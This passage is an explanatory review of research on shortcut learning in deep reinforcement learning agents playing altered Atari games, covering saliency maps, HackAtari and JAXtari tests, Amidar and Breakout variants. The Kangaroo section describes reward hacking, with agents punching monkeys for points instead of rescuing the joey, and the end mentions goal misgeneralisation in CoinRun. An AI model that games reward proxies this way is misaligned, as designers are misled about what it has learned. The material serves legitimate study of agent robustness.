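where I is the original stack of frames, I′ is the same stack with the patch blurred in the latest frame, and π is the network's output, which is a list of numbers with one for each action. The double bars denote the length of the difference between the two lists. Repeating this across the screen produces the map.

Delfosse and colleagues made heat maps of their pixel agents playing Pong, and the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. Either a skilled player or an agent that copies its opponent could produce this pattern. A skilled player would attend to the ball to know where to stand, its own paddle to know how far to move, and the opponent to know where to aim. An agent that copies its opponent also has to process both paddles, and it may use the ball a little. The same agents failed when the opponent disappeared.

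A heat map gives each place on the screen one number, which measures how much that place matters but not how the agent uses it. The decision tree exposed a rule about the difference in height between two paddles, and a map that scores each place separately can't show a relation between places. Squaring the change in output also discards its direction, so if the opponent is bright on the map, the agent could be following the opponent or aiming where the opponent isn't.

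A saliency map of the two-cue network from the previous section would highlight both cues. The network computes 0.1b + 0.9e, where b is the ball's height and e the opponent's, so in principle the opponent should be much brighter. But Beylier and colleagues note that saliency maps are also sensitive to an object's size, colour and edges. A paddle is bigger than a ball, so a viewer who saw a brighter paddle could not be sure that the policy depended on it more.

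Researchers also rarely tested their interpretations of saliency maps. Akanksha Atrey, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen criticised this practice in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), and Beylier and colleagues cite their finding that only 7% of interpretability claims had been verified experimentally. Typically, a researcher made maps for a few frames from one trained agent and described a strategy that would fit them. This invites confirmation bias, because someone who knows how to play Pong will readily see good play in the maps. Song and colleagues did better with Sonic, because they tested what their maps suggested by covering the scoreboard and retraining the agent.

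### Attention over the course of training

Beylier and colleagues set out to make heat maps more dependable by turning them into numbers, following those numbers through training and checking them against behaviour. They mostly use a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the network's output and works backwards, dividing each unit's share of the credit among the units that fed into it, until every pixel has a share. They then add up the shares of all the pixels that belong to an object. In simplified form, the attention to object o is

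h(o) = average over screens x of the sum of R_p(x) over the pixels p in o

where R_p(x) is the relevance of pixel p on screen x. They used the same 50 screens throughout a game's training. If the attention to an object changes between two points in training, the cause must lie in the network's weights, because the object's size and edges have stayed the same.

They trained ten agents on Breakout with each of four algorithms: DQN, PPO, QR-DQN (another relative of DQN that predicts a distribution of rewards) and A2C (which, like PPO, adjusts its policy directly). Early on, before their scores had improved much, all the agents shifted attention from the bricks and the score display to the ball and the paddle. DQN and QR-DQN later returned to the bricks, which ended up with about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for PPO and A2C. One could not have inferred this difference from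 the scores, because QR-DQN reached about 400 points, like PPO and A2C, while DQN levelled off at around 200.

The researchers then changed the colour of the bricks and calculated

Δr = (score on altered game − score on original game) / score on original game

A Δr of 0 means no change, and −1 means the agent scores nothing. DQN and QR-DQN approached −1 during training, while PPO and A2C stayed near 0. As a control, the researchers changed a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above the bricks, and no algorithm's performance suffered. This makes it unlikely that DQN and QR-DQN simply fail whenever part of the screen looks different.

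Part of the explanation seems to be the replay buffer, a store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN repeatedly learn from. When Beylier and colleagues varied its size from 100 to 1,000,000 stored steps, larger buffers raised attention to the bricks from about 25% to about 60%. DQN agents with small buffers coped better with recoloured bricks. The effect was weaker in QR-DQN, and each setting had only three agents.

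A DQN agent does not necessarily depend on the colour of the bricks. The one that Blüml and colleagues tested scored 123 in ordinary Breakout and 144 when all the bricks were red, a difference well within the uncertainty. The two groups used different trained agents and different recolourings, and either could explain why their results differ. A finding about one trained agent may not hold for another trained with the same algorithm.

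Beylier and colleagues also built a version of Pong whose rewards they could control. One variant had a single ball. Another added a second ball that earned nothing, and in a third the agent gained a point whenever it hit the second ball and lost one whenever it missed. The agents, all trained with A2C, paid most attention to the first ball when only that ball earned points, and to the second ball when both did. The researchers then gave 20 agents from each variant 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents mostly went for the ball they had paid more attention to. Those trained with the worthless second ball sometimes went for it, in line with the attention they still paid it. Training agents with the balls' colours swapped left the overall pattern of attention unchanged.

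This links attention to behaviour, but it does not show what the agents used to find the first ball. In this version of Pong too, the program places the opponent at the height of the first ball. If the opponent behaved as usual during the trials, an agent that copied it would also have ended up at the first ball. Copying cannot explain a preference for the second ball, so the evidence is stronger for the agents trained to prefer the second ball.

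A last experiment used a simulated human arm that had to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. The agents relied more on proprioception, the sense of the arm's own position and movement, than on vision, which is reasonable when the buttons never move. When Beylier and colleagues trained other agents with buttons that shifted by 10 centimetres, those agents attended significantly more to the sight of the buttons, although they performed much worse, averaging −4.5 compared with 76.4. The comparison supports the idea that agents can press fixed buttons without looking at them. A more direct test would be to train agents with fixed buttons, then move the buttons and see whether the agents press the old positions.

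For detecting the Pong shortcut, attention profiles have the same weakness as the maps they summarise. They assign attention to objects, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that they may obscure relations such as distances and speeds. A profile could show that an agent attends heavily to its opponent, but not that the agent is copying the opponent. Heavy attention would still be a good reason to run an experiment.

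### Changing the cue and nothing else

To identify a shortcut, an intervention has to change the suspected cue and leave everything else as it was in training. In the two-cue network, whose output is 0.1b + 0.9e, moving both the ball and the opponent up by 10 units raises the output by 10, exactly as it would for an agent that follows only the ball. Moving only the opponent up by 10 raises the output by 9, and moving only the ball up by 10 raises it by 1. These two separate changes recover both weights, which no amount of ordinary play could do. A real network is not linear, so a tester would have to repeat the comparison at many positions of the ball and the opponent.

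LazyEnemy comes closer to this standard than NoEnemy, but no test on Pong can meet it perfectly. The ball and the opponent were almost always at matching heights in training, so any screen that separates them is to some extent unfamiliar. The agents could have missed the ball because the mismatch confused them, even if they had not been copying the opponent. The score can't be used to rule this out, because an agent loses a point for a missed ball whatever the reason.

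The position of the agent's paddle could show whether the agent is copying its opponent or is only confused by the change. If it is copying, moving the opponent up or down should move the agent's paddle in the same direction by a similar amount, even when the ball follows the same path each time. If it is only confused, there is no reason to expect its errors to track the opponent so closely. The decision tree already provides this kind of evidence for the object-based agent, because it contains an explicit comparison between the paddles. For the pixel agents, the evidence is a large fall in score that is specific to a change in the opponent and matches what copying would predict. Copying is therefore the best explanation, though this evidence is less direct than the tree.

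IMPALA's score held up in LazyEnemy, at 6 points, which is good evidence that the agent did not depend much on the opponent's movement while the ball was approaching. It could still depend on something that LazyEnemy does not change, such as the colours of the paddles or the way the opponent moves once the ball is heading back. Each of these possibilities would need a separate test.

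## What happens when Atari games are made easier?

The collapse that followed freezing Pong's opponent could have been peculiar to Pong, so Blüml and colleagues also tested pixel agents on altered versions of sixteen other Atari games. Most of the alterations either make a game easier or change something that should not matter to a player, such as the colour of an object.

Earlier tests had often made games harder. In 2018, Jesse Farebrother, Marlos Machado and Michael Bowling showed that DQN agents cope badly with more complicated versions of the games they trained on. That result is hard to interpret because people also tend to score less when a game gets harder, so the drop in score combines the effect of the added difficulty with the agent's failure to adapt. When a game gets easier, the score should rise. If it falls instead, the agent must have failed to adapt.

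This argument requires knowing that a game has become easier. Blüml and colleagues call a variation a simplification if people keep or improve their scores on it, and they tested people on 15 variations. For the other variations, readers have to rely on the designers' judgement. The argument also doesn't show why the agent failed to adapt, and a shortcut is only one possible reason.

### The altered games

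The researchers made their variations with HackAtari, the memory-overwriting software also used to freeze the opponent in Pong. It offers more than 224 variations of over 33 games. In the platform game Kangaroo, it can switch off the monkeys and coconuts that threaten the player. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, it can stop the traffic.

The researchers chose 17 games for which trained agents were publicly available and tested one to four variations of each, for a total of 32 variations. C51 was available for only 12 of the games. Every agent had trained on the original game for 200 million frames, about 39 days of continuous play, and none had trained on the variations. They trained the PPO agents themselves and downloaded the other five kinds.

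Each result comes from 30 episodes, ten for each of three random seeds. It is unclear what the seeds varied, because the paper refers to three separately trained agents in one passage and three evaluation seeds in another. If the seeds changed only the evaluation, the confidence intervals show how much one network's score varies between episodes, but not whether a second training run would produce the same weakness.

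### Turning scores into percentages

To compare games with different scoring, Blüml and colleagues calculate a performance change:

PC = [(M_altered − R_altered) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|

M is the agent's score and R is the score of random play in the same version of the game. A PC of 0% means the agent's lead over random play is unchanged, −100% means the lead is gone, and +100% means it has doubled.

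In ordinary Pong, PPO scored 18 and random play scored −20.62, so PPO led by 38.62 points. With the lazy opponent, PPO scored −15 and random play's score stayed the same, so PPO's lead fell to 5.62 points. The performance change is (5.62 − 38.62) / 38.62, or about −85%.

The formula uses a separate random score for each version because altering a game can change how easy it is to score points. One variation of Asterix replaces the hero with his friend Obelix, which raises the random score from 219 to 2,063. PPO's score fell 35%, from 8,588 to 5,594, but its lead over random play fell 58%.

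Subtracting the random score doesn't fully solve the problem. In the same variation, i-DQN's score rose from 4,017 to 6,269, an improvement of 11% under the formula. But i-DQN had scored 18 times as much as random play in the original game and only 3 times as much in the variation. If the change mainly made each object worth more, i-DQN was playing considerably worse in the variation, despite the 11% gain.

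The percentages also become erratic when an agent barely beat random play in the original game. In a version of Bowling with only two pins, PPO's score rose from 67 to 80. Random play scored 63 in the original and 90 in the variation, so the formula gives a performance change of −369% even though PPO's score went up. The 63 is suspicious, because the usual reference value for random play in Bowling is 23, and random play scored 24 in a variation that only moves the player. The percentages are therefore safer to read alongside the raw scores.

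### What the agents scored

The table gives scores in the original game and then in the variation, as interquartile means.

| Game and change | DQN | C51 | PPO | IMPALA | i-DQN | MDQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 32 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 33 → 0 | 34 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 9,669 → 19 | 7,456 → 6 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,588 → 81 |
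| Frostbite, ice floes still | 5,431 → 198 | 5,165 → 22 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 6,198 → 0 | 8,349 → 28 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 123,623 → 0 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 6,336 → 1,134 | 18,170 → 1,392 |
| Boxing, player red | 92 → −2 | 77 → −7 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 41 → 2 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 259 → 8 | 284 → 15 |
| Breakout, all bricks red | 123 → 144 | 41 → 23 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | 259 → 103 | 284 → 261 |
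| StarGunner, flyers still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 31,894 → 24,856 | 29,288 → 4,244 | 166,881 → 878,106 | 55,411 → 68,684 | 63,181 → 190,569 |

In Kangaroo, Frostbite and Boxing, all six agents lost nearly all the score they had gained through training after changes that look harmless or helpful to a person. The same happened in Freeway to every agent except IMPALA and, to some extent, PPO. These drops are far too large to be chance variation between episodes.

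Agents coped with some variations, however. Making all the bricks in Breakout red had no clear effect on four of the six agents. In StarGunner, a space shooter, IMPALA scored about five times as much when the flying enemies stayed still, DQN four times and MDQN three times. These agents evidently took advantage of the easier targets, but PPO lost most of its score on the same variation.

The paper's headline comparison makes failure look more common than it was across the full set of variations. It covers 15 variations, one per game, which the researchers selected partly because most agents did badly on them. When their formula is applied to the published scores, PPO lost more than half its performance on 13 of those 15, but on only 7 of the other 17. The selection makes sense for a study of whether people can cope where agents cannot, but the proportion of failures among the 15 is weak evidence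 of how often an agent would fail on a change picked at random.

Blüml and colleagues conclude that deep agents "consistently rely on shortcut learning". The scores show that the agents are brittle, but altering a game can lower a score in at least three ways. It can remove the agent's source of points, make the picture unfamiliar, or break the link between a misleading cue and the right action. Only the last involves a shortcut in the sense of the Pong example.

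### When the points disappear

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her joey at the top of the screen. She earns points by reaching the joey, collecting fruit and punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents prioritise killing enemies over rescuing the joey. The variation without dangers removes the monkeys, along with the points an agent earns by punching them.

An agent that got its points by punching monkeys would lose them in this variation even if it had never relied on a misleading cue. Punching monkeys earns points in the original game, so the agent was right to do it. PPO's 13,525 points in the original game correspond to a human-normalised score of about 450%, so a reader who saw only the score would think the agent had mastered the game.

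Seaquest is similar. The player commands a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and rescues divers. When the enemies are removed, an agent can no longer score by shooting. In River Raid, the player flies a jet over a river. In one variation, the agent can fire only when an obstacle is unavoidable, and PPO's score fell from 16,186 to 933.

The paper's argument implies a reply to this objection. The joey and the fruit are still in Kangaroo and the route to them is now safe, so a player who understood the aim of the game would go and get them. People who played this version scored points, but PPO scored none and no agent averaged more than 81.

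This is a good reason not to treat the original score as evidence that the agent understands the game. It is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because an agent may lack a skill without having learned a false rule in its place. Training may never have given an agent with a steady supply of monkeys much reason to climb up and rescue the joey. The PPO agents used a discount factor of 0.99, so a reward 500 decisions away, or about 33 seconds of play, counted for less than 1% of an immediate one.

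The behaviour is closer to reward hacking than to copying the opponent in Pong. The designers wanted the agent to rescue the joey, but the game also gave points for punching monkeys, and the agent collected those points. A breakdown of the agent's score in the original game would help to explain why the score fell when the monkeys were removed. If almost all of its points came from monkeys, removing them would account for the fall. If it regularly reached the joey in the original but stopped doing so without the monkeys, something else must also have gone wrong.

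The Seaquest results suggest that agents can learn more than one way to score. Without enemies, MDQN still earned 1,392 points and i-DQN 1,134, presumably by rescuing divers. Those are small fractions of their scores in the original game, but well above the 0 that random play earned in the same version without enemies.

### When the picture looks wrong

The Boxing variation only turns the agent's boxer red and leaves the available points unchanged. A person would hardly need to adjust, but all six agents dropped to about the level of random play.

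The PPO agents, like most Atari agents, received the screen in greyscale, shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels, so red reached them only as a shade of grey. A common conversion computes the grey level as 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Pure red at full strength becomes 76, and so does pure green at about half strength. Two colours that most people easily tell apart can therefore look identical to an agent. A recoloured boxer might have become unfamiliar to the agents or hard to distinguish from the background, and the score would fall in either case.

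The two Breakout variations show that which objects change matters more than how much of the screen changes. PPO scored 391 in the original game and 413 when the bricks were red, although the bricks take up much more of the screen than the paddle and ball. It scored 4 when the paddle and ball were red. So PPO can tolerate an unfamiliar picture, provided that the paddle and ball look as they did in training.

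A good player has to follow those objects. An agent that had learned to steer by the ball, as its designers intended, would also fail if it could no longer recognise the ball. The Breakout result is therefore poor evidence that PPO relied on a shortcut, and may even be slight evidence that it didn't.

This could still be called a shortcut under the definition of Geirhos and colleagues, because a rule such as "the ball is the small patch with this shade of grey" works in training and fails when the shade changes. But a network has to recognise a ball by some aspect of its appearance, and if every ball it has seen had the same shade, nothing in its training indicated that the shade was irrelevant. This is a real weakness in how the agent finds the ball, whereas the fault in Pong was in how the agent chose to move its paddle.

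Other variations point to more questionable dependence on the picture:

- In StarGunner, i-DQN's score fell from 55,411 to 9,726 when the mountains in the scenery disappeared, but stayed at 53,965 when they merely stopped moving. Removing the mountains had little effect on DQN, MDQN or IMPALA.
- In Space Invaders, moving the player's shields three pixels to the right cut DQN's score from 4,173 to 475 and i-DQN's from 3,225 to 1,037. PPO dropped only from 1,406 to 1,158. On a screen shrunk from 160 to 84 pixels across, the shields had moved by about one and a half pixels.
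- In River Raid, a change of colours left the five agents tested with scores between 234 and 721. Random play scored 1,476 in the same version.

The Space Invaders variation moves the shields by either one pixel or three. i-DQN scored 3,853 with the one-pixel shift, no worse than in the original game, but its score collapsed with the three-pixel shift. The agent may have used the shields as landmarks when deciding where to stand or shoot, which would be a shortcut. Alternatively, the network's response to the whole image may have changed once the shields had moved far enough. A tester could distinguish these explanations by moving the shields left and right and checking whether the agent's cannon shifts by the same amount.

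In River Raid, the agents did worse than random play, so their trained responses to the new colours must have been harmful. If the unfamiliar picture had simply made them lose their skill, they would have scored about as well as random play. Colour was very probably the cause, because agents that received masks of the objects instead of coloured pixels kept nearly all of their scores.

Different agents also depended on different visual details of the same game. One variation of the maze game Amidar changes how the player's character looks, and another replaces all the enemies with pigs. PPO lost 74% of its performance when the player changed but improved by 25% when the enemies did. i-DQN lost 21% when the player changed and 90% when the enemies did. The game alone therefore does not determine which details an agent depends on.

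As in Pong, the paper describes PPO's network in two conflicting ways, so it is hard to tell whether a difference between PPO and IMPALA comes from the learning algorithm or the network.

### When a cue stops working

Pong has the best evidence of a real shortcut because it is the only game for which researchers had all three of these: a readable decision tree that compared the two paddles, an obvious reason why copying the opponent works in training, and a variation that changed only how the opponent moved.

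Freeway seems similar at first. The chicken can move only up and down, and an agent must time its crossing to avoid the cars. When the cars stop and leave the way clear, the agent only has to keep the chicken walking. An agent that had learned to wait for a particular pattern of moving cars might wait forever and score 0.

A second Freeway variation, which also stops all the cars but leaves them at the edge of the screen, complicates this explanation. PPO scored 39 there, compared with 31 in the original game, and C51 scored 34. IMPALA scored only 11 with the cars at the edge, but 35 in the first variation, shown in the table. PPO and C51 therefore do not need the cars to move, and their failure in the first variation must have something to do with where the cars stood. PPO's result in that variation was also unusually uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0 to 20, which suggests that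 it crossed well in some episodes and hardly at all in others.

These results fit an agent that reacts to particular arrangements of cars and has no general rule such as "go if nothing is coming". That would still be a failure of generalisation, but it is hard to identify a single misleading cue behind it. An unfamiliar arrangement is also an unfamiliar picture, so either explanation could account for the falls in Freeway performance.

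In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between ice floes. The variation lines up the floes and stops them from drifting, so the player no longer has to time the jumps. All six agents lost more than 90% of their performance. They may have relied on the movement of the ice to decide when to jump.

Random play also did worse, though, dropping from 71 points to 8. If the change had made every aspect of the game easier, random jumps should have landed on the ice at least as often as before. Perhaps a floe used to drift to the player eventually, whereas the player now has to walk to the right spot before jumping. People would see this immediately, but an agent that had always been able to wait for the ice would never have needed to learn to walk to it. It would fail for lack of practice, whether or not a cue misled it.

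Some variations also change the rules enough that an old way of playing no longer works. In one version of James Bond, the player's shots go straight up instead of diagonally. DQN's score fell from 972 to 22 and PPO's from 2,216 to 481. Even a good human player would have to learn to aim again and would probably score lower in the first few games. In a version of Bank Heist that replaces two of the banks with police cars, all five agents tested scored 0, but being constantly chased by the police can also make the game harder for people.

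The 32 variations give strong evidence that high scores in the original games do not imply robust play, but much weaker evidence that shortcuts caused most of the failures. One reason, which Blüml and colleagues acknowledge, is that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, so it can be hard to judge what a given drop in score means. They also warn that once HackAtari becomes popular, researchers may tune their agents to its changes.

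### A second round of tests, in rebuilt games

HackAtari changes games by overwriting the console's memory, so it cannot change anything that is not stored there, such as the positions of the ladders in Kangaroo. For *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) instead rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so they can change any rule, object or reward. The games also run directly on graphics processors, which makes training much faster. A PPO agent learning from pixels can complete 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor.

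A rewritten game is useful for this purpose only if it resembles the original. The researchers had language models compile each game's rules from manuals and documentation and check the new code against them. People then reviewed the results and played the two versions side by side. In Frostbite, this check showed that reversing the drift of the ice normally removes a block from the player's igloo, but not once the igloo is complete, a detail missing from the documentation. PPO also learned at a similar rate in both versions and reached scores of the same order of magnitude, though that is a fairly loose standard.

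For the robustness test, they trained PPO on 15 unaltered games. Some were from the earlier study, including Pong, Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Kangaroo and Seaquest, and others were new, including Tennis, Skiing and Enduro. Training lasted 10 million steps (40 million frames), a fifth as long as in the earlier study. They trained three agents per game with different random seeds and tested each for 10 episodes on every variation, again without further training. They calculated performance change with the same formula.

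Performance fell on most combinations of game and variation and rarely improved. The pixel agents failed after some changes that simplified the game and others that only replaced the images of objects without affecting play. Delfosse and colleagues also report that agents found the same shortcuts in the rewritten games as in the originals, for example in Kangaroo and Bank Heist.

This repeats the finding that agents trained on one version of a game often do badly on another. It adds new games, a wider range of changes and independently written software, so the earlier drops in performance are unlikely to be a side effect of altering the console's memory. The three agents for each game were also trained separately, so the result is less likely to depend on a few unlucky training runs.

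This study is not an independent replication, however, because several people worked on both studies, including Quentin Delfosse, Jannis Blüml and Kristian Kersting. It also tested only one learning algorithm. It supports the claim about simplifications less than the general claim about brittleness, because it mixes different kinds of variation. Breakout can have a larger or smaller paddle. Gravitar, a game of flying between planets, can have no gravity or stronger gravity, and one variation makes the ship burn fuel five times as fast. Some variations change the rewards, for example by penalising the player for shooting. The average fall in performance could therefore come largely from games that became harder, or from scoring that penalised what the agent had learned to do.

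Delfosse and colleagues caution that some changes to a game alter the goal, the difficulty or the best way to play, which can make comparisons ambiguous. They recommend reporting simplifications separately from harder variations and from changes to appearance, rules or rewards.

They also report the average size of the performance change, regardless of its direction. It stays well above zero, which they take as a sign of consistent collapses, but gains raise this measure as much as losses do. If an agent gains 20% on one variation and loses 20% on another, its average change is 0, but the average size of the change is 20%. Even random differences between episodes would keep this measure above zero. The evidence of a general decline comes from the average that counts losses as negative.

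Two features of the training make the falls harder to attribute to shortcuts. The researchers switched off sticky actions, which randomly repeat the agent's previous move, so some agents may have relied more on memorised play than those in the earlier study. They also counted every gain during training as +1 and every loss as −1, regardless of size. Rescuing the joey in Kangaroo therefore earned the agent no more reward than punching one monkey, which makes a preference for punching monkeys even less surprising.

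The rewritten games should make it easier to separate the causes of a drop in performance. In Frostbite, for example, one setting stops the ice from drifting, another centres the floes, and a third lines them up off-centre. Testing these settings separately and together would show whether an agent needs the ice to move or has trouble getting into position. In Kangaroo, a tester can remove the monkeys but leave the falling coconut, or keep the monkeys but make them look like chickens. If an agent kept punching the chickens and scoring, its failure without monkeys would be due to the missing points and not to an unfamiliar picture.

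### Does a game-playing agent have to generalise?

Whether any of these drops in performance is a defect depends on what the simulator is for. Sometimes the aim is to solve the simulator itself. If a team wants only the highest possible score in ordinary Pong, how the agent plays against a frozen opponent is irrelevant.

More often, researchers use Atari as a stand-in for something else. They may want to know which algorithms would work for an agent learning in the real world, where it cannot restart at will or practise for billions of frames. A method that depends on exploiting the simulator is of little use to them, however well it scores. These researchers have the most reason to worry about shortcuts, because the quirks of Pong's opponent won't exist in the setting they care about.

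Blüml and colleagues also want to know whether a trained agent has learned the reasoning a person would use in the same game, and they object to treating a human-level score as proof that it has. Testing the agent without further training suits this aim, since people can usually keep playing when a colour changes. The same kind of test suits anyone who plans to train an agent in a simulator, fix its weights and use it elsewhere.

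A test without further training is less informative about an agent that will keep learning after deployment. The important questions are then how much the agent loses while it adjusts and how long that takes. Two agents that dropped to −15 in altered Pong would get the same result in this test, even if one could recover with a few more minutes of play and the other never could.

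## What do changes of layout, goal and opponent reveal?

Besides making a game easier, researchers can find out what a trained agent depends on by changing the game's layout, moving its goal or replacing the opponent. They had tried all three before HackAtari existed. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) rearranged Breakout in *Schema Networks*, and Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) altered the starting board of the maze game Amidar in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) used alternative modes that the original designers had put into the Atari cartridges for *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*. Langosco and colleagues moved the goal, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat a program that plays the board game Go in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

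| Test | What went together in training | What the test pulled apart | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, raised paddle | The paddle and one height on the screen | The paddle sits a few pixels higher | Averaged 0.6 points from pixels |
| Amidar, filled segments | The start of a game and an empty board | Part of the board is already complete | Mostly stood still |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | The shields and fixed positions | The shields slide from side to side | Scored 259, compared with 699 in the default game |
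| CoinRun, moved coin | The coin and the right-hand end | The coin lies elsewhere | Ran to the right-hand end |
| Maze, moved cheese | The cheese and the top right corner | The cheese lies elsewhere | Went to the corner |
| Maze, gem and line | Yellow and the shape of a line | One object is yellow, the other is a line | Usually chose the yellow gem |
| Keys and chests | Collecting keys and opening more chests | Keys outnumber chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
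| Go, new opponent | The opponent and the program's own style of play | The opponent has trained to exploit the program | Lost 97% of games at a superhuman setting |

### A raised paddle and an extra wall

Kansky and colleagues trained two systems on their own version of Breakout. One was a deep RL agent that used A3C, an algorithm in which several copies of an agent play at once and pool their experience. The other was their Schema Network, which learns cause-and-effect rules between objects and uses them to plan its moves.

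They then tested both systems on new layouts without further training. In one, the paddle was a few pixels higher. In another, a wall in the middle of the screen forced the player to aim around it. In "random target", a group of bricks disappeared when hit and reappeared elsewhere, and "juggling" had no bricks, only three balls to keep in play.

| Layout | A3C, pixels only | A3C, pixels and object labels | Schema Network |
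|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | not reported | not reported | 36.3 |
| Raised paddle | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Middle wall | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Random target | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Juggling | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The paddle's height never changed in training, so an agent could learn where the ball would be when it reached that height without learning that the paddle has to meet the ball. When the paddle is raised, it has to meet a diagonally travelling ball at a different horizontal position from the one the agent learned to predict. The Schema Network's scores show that the new layouts were still playable using rules that can be learned from the standard game.

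The A3C results are weaker evidence than they look. Without A3C's score in the standard game, we can't calculate how far its score fell. The agent may simply have played poorly, since it had trained for only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of what the HackAtari agents had. Its scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20 for the raised paddle. The Schema Network had the added advantage of a perfect list of objects. When the researchers gave A3C similar information, its average score rose for the raised paddle and for juggling but not for the other two layouts, and it stayed well below the Schema Network's on all four.

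In another experiment, A3C and the Schema Network trained until they stopped improving. The player gained a point for hitting a brick in any of six colours and lost a point for hitting one in either of two others. The bad bricks appeared at random positions about a third of the time. For the test, the researchers put all the good bricks on one side and all the bad ones on the other. A3C averaged −3.8 from pixels and 1.6 with object labels, compared with 5.8 for the Schema Network.

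If a third of the bricks are bad, an agent that ignores colour still earns 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of a point per brick on average, so training rewards it just for keeping the ball in play. When half the bricks are bad, the same behaviour earns nothing on average, which fits A3C's scores. Colour was reliable throughout, so the agent wasn't misled by a false cue. It had evidently learned too little about colour to aim at the right side.

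### Amidar from an unfamiliar start

In Amidar, the player walks along the lines of a grid and scores the first time it completes each segment. Touching one of the five enemies ends the game. Witty and colleagues wrote a copy of the game that let them alter the board before play began.

Testing an agent in its training game covers only on-policy states, the situations it reaches by following its own policy. Off-policy states are ones it could have reached by playing differently. An unreachable state, such as a board with a segment completed before the player has moved, makes sense under the rules but can never arise from the usual start.

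Their agent was an improved DQN trained for about 50 million actions. Every game began with the player in the same place and the board empty, and the enemies followed a fixed timetable. When the researchers filled in one segment in advance, the agent's reward fell about tenfold, even though the player was closer to finishing the level. With one to four segments filled, or with the player starting at a random place, the agent mostly stood still and often died without completing a segment. It coped better when it took over a game from a person or another agent, so the problem was not just that it started from a position it had not reached itself.

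To find out whether the altered boards were harder, the researchers trained new agents on them. Those trained with filled segments earned 77% of what the original agent earned on the ordinary board, and those trained with random starts earned 90%. The altered boards were therefore about as learnable as the original, and most of the original agent's failure must have come from its training. Removing one to four enemies should have made the game safer, but even agents trained that way earned only 14%, so we can learn little about the original agent from a low score on this variation.

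DQN predicts future reward, which allowed the researchers to compare its predictions with what happened. They define the value estimate error in state s as

VEE(s) = v̂(s) − v_π(s)

where v̂(s) is the reward the network predicts and v_π(s) is the reward the agent goes on to earn. In the ordinary game the errors were small and fell on both sides of zero. In off-policy and unreachable states the network consistently predicted too much, and the errors were largest where the agent did worst. Anyone monitoring the network's own predictions would have had no warning that the agent was about to stand still.

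The researchers also measured how far the activity in the network's last layer was from its activity in training. The distance was greatest for filled segments and random starts, the changes that harmed performance most. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to explain the agent's failures in Amidar better than a shortcut does. If a cue had misled the agent, we would expect the network to respond to the new situation as if it were a familiar one, as when a frozen opponent in Pong makes the agent hold its paddle still.

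### Modes built for human players

Many Atari cartridges came with several versions of the same game. Farebrother and colleagues consider these versions a fair test because their designers made them to entertain people, not to test AI. They trained DQN on the default versions of four games for 50 million frames, tested it on other versions for 100 episodes, and repeated the whole procedure five times. For comparison, they trained agents from scratch on each of those other versions for the same number of frames.

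| Game and mode | DQN in the default game | Default agent in the new mode | New agent trained in that mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, some cars change speed | 31.4 | 15.8 | 29.9 |
| Freeway, more and faster traffic | 31.4 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| Hero, start at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 1,425 |
| Breakout, bricks hidden until hit | 72.5 | 43.4 | 67.6 |
| Space Invaders, moving shields | 699 | 259 | 754 |
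| Space Invaders, aliens hidden until hit | 699 | 179 | 518 |

The moving shields in Space Invaders give the clearest result. A new agent did at least as well with them as without them, so the mode is no harder for DQN to learn. Yet the default agent scored only about a third as much as the new one in this mode. Similarly, in the later HackAtari result, moving the shields by three pixels ruined another DQN agent's score. In Breakout, the agent kept more than half its score when the bricks were invisible, presumably because the ball and paddle looked and behaved as before.

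Results in other modes are harder to interpret. Heavy traffic makes Freeway difficult for any agent, and the new agent averaged only 4.8, with a standard deviation of 9.3. Even so, the default agent did remarkably badly after its training, scoring below the 5.0 earned by a policy that ignores the screen and repeats the single best action.

In Hero, a player works through mazes to rescue trapped miners. The default agent got no further than level 3 or 4, so it had never encountered level 5, where the new mode begins. Farebrother and colleagues note that level 5 adds few new rules, and they suspect that the agent had memorised routes. If so, it had overfitted to particular levels, but a more general lack of skill could also explain the scores.

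They also tested the Freeway agent every 500,000 frames during training. At first, its scores in the heavy-traffic modes rose along with its score in the default game. Then they fell, while the agent kept refining its play in the game it was training on. Witty and colleagues saw a similar effect in Amidar, where stopping training early made the agent slightly more robust. More training can therefore improve an agent's score in the game it trains on while making it worse at variations of that game.

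Cartridge modes often change several things at once. HackAtari and JAXtari's rewritten games have since let researchers change one thing at a time, but most of their published tests do not include the agents trained from scratch that made the Space Invaders result so clear.

### The coin, the wall and the right-hand end

All these agents lost much of their skill when the game changed. The CoinRun agent of Langosco and colleagues kept its skill but ran past the moved coin to the right-hand end of the level. It had trained with PPO on 100,000 automatically generated levels, far too many to memorise one by one, and could jump over obstacles and avoid enemies on levels it had never seen.

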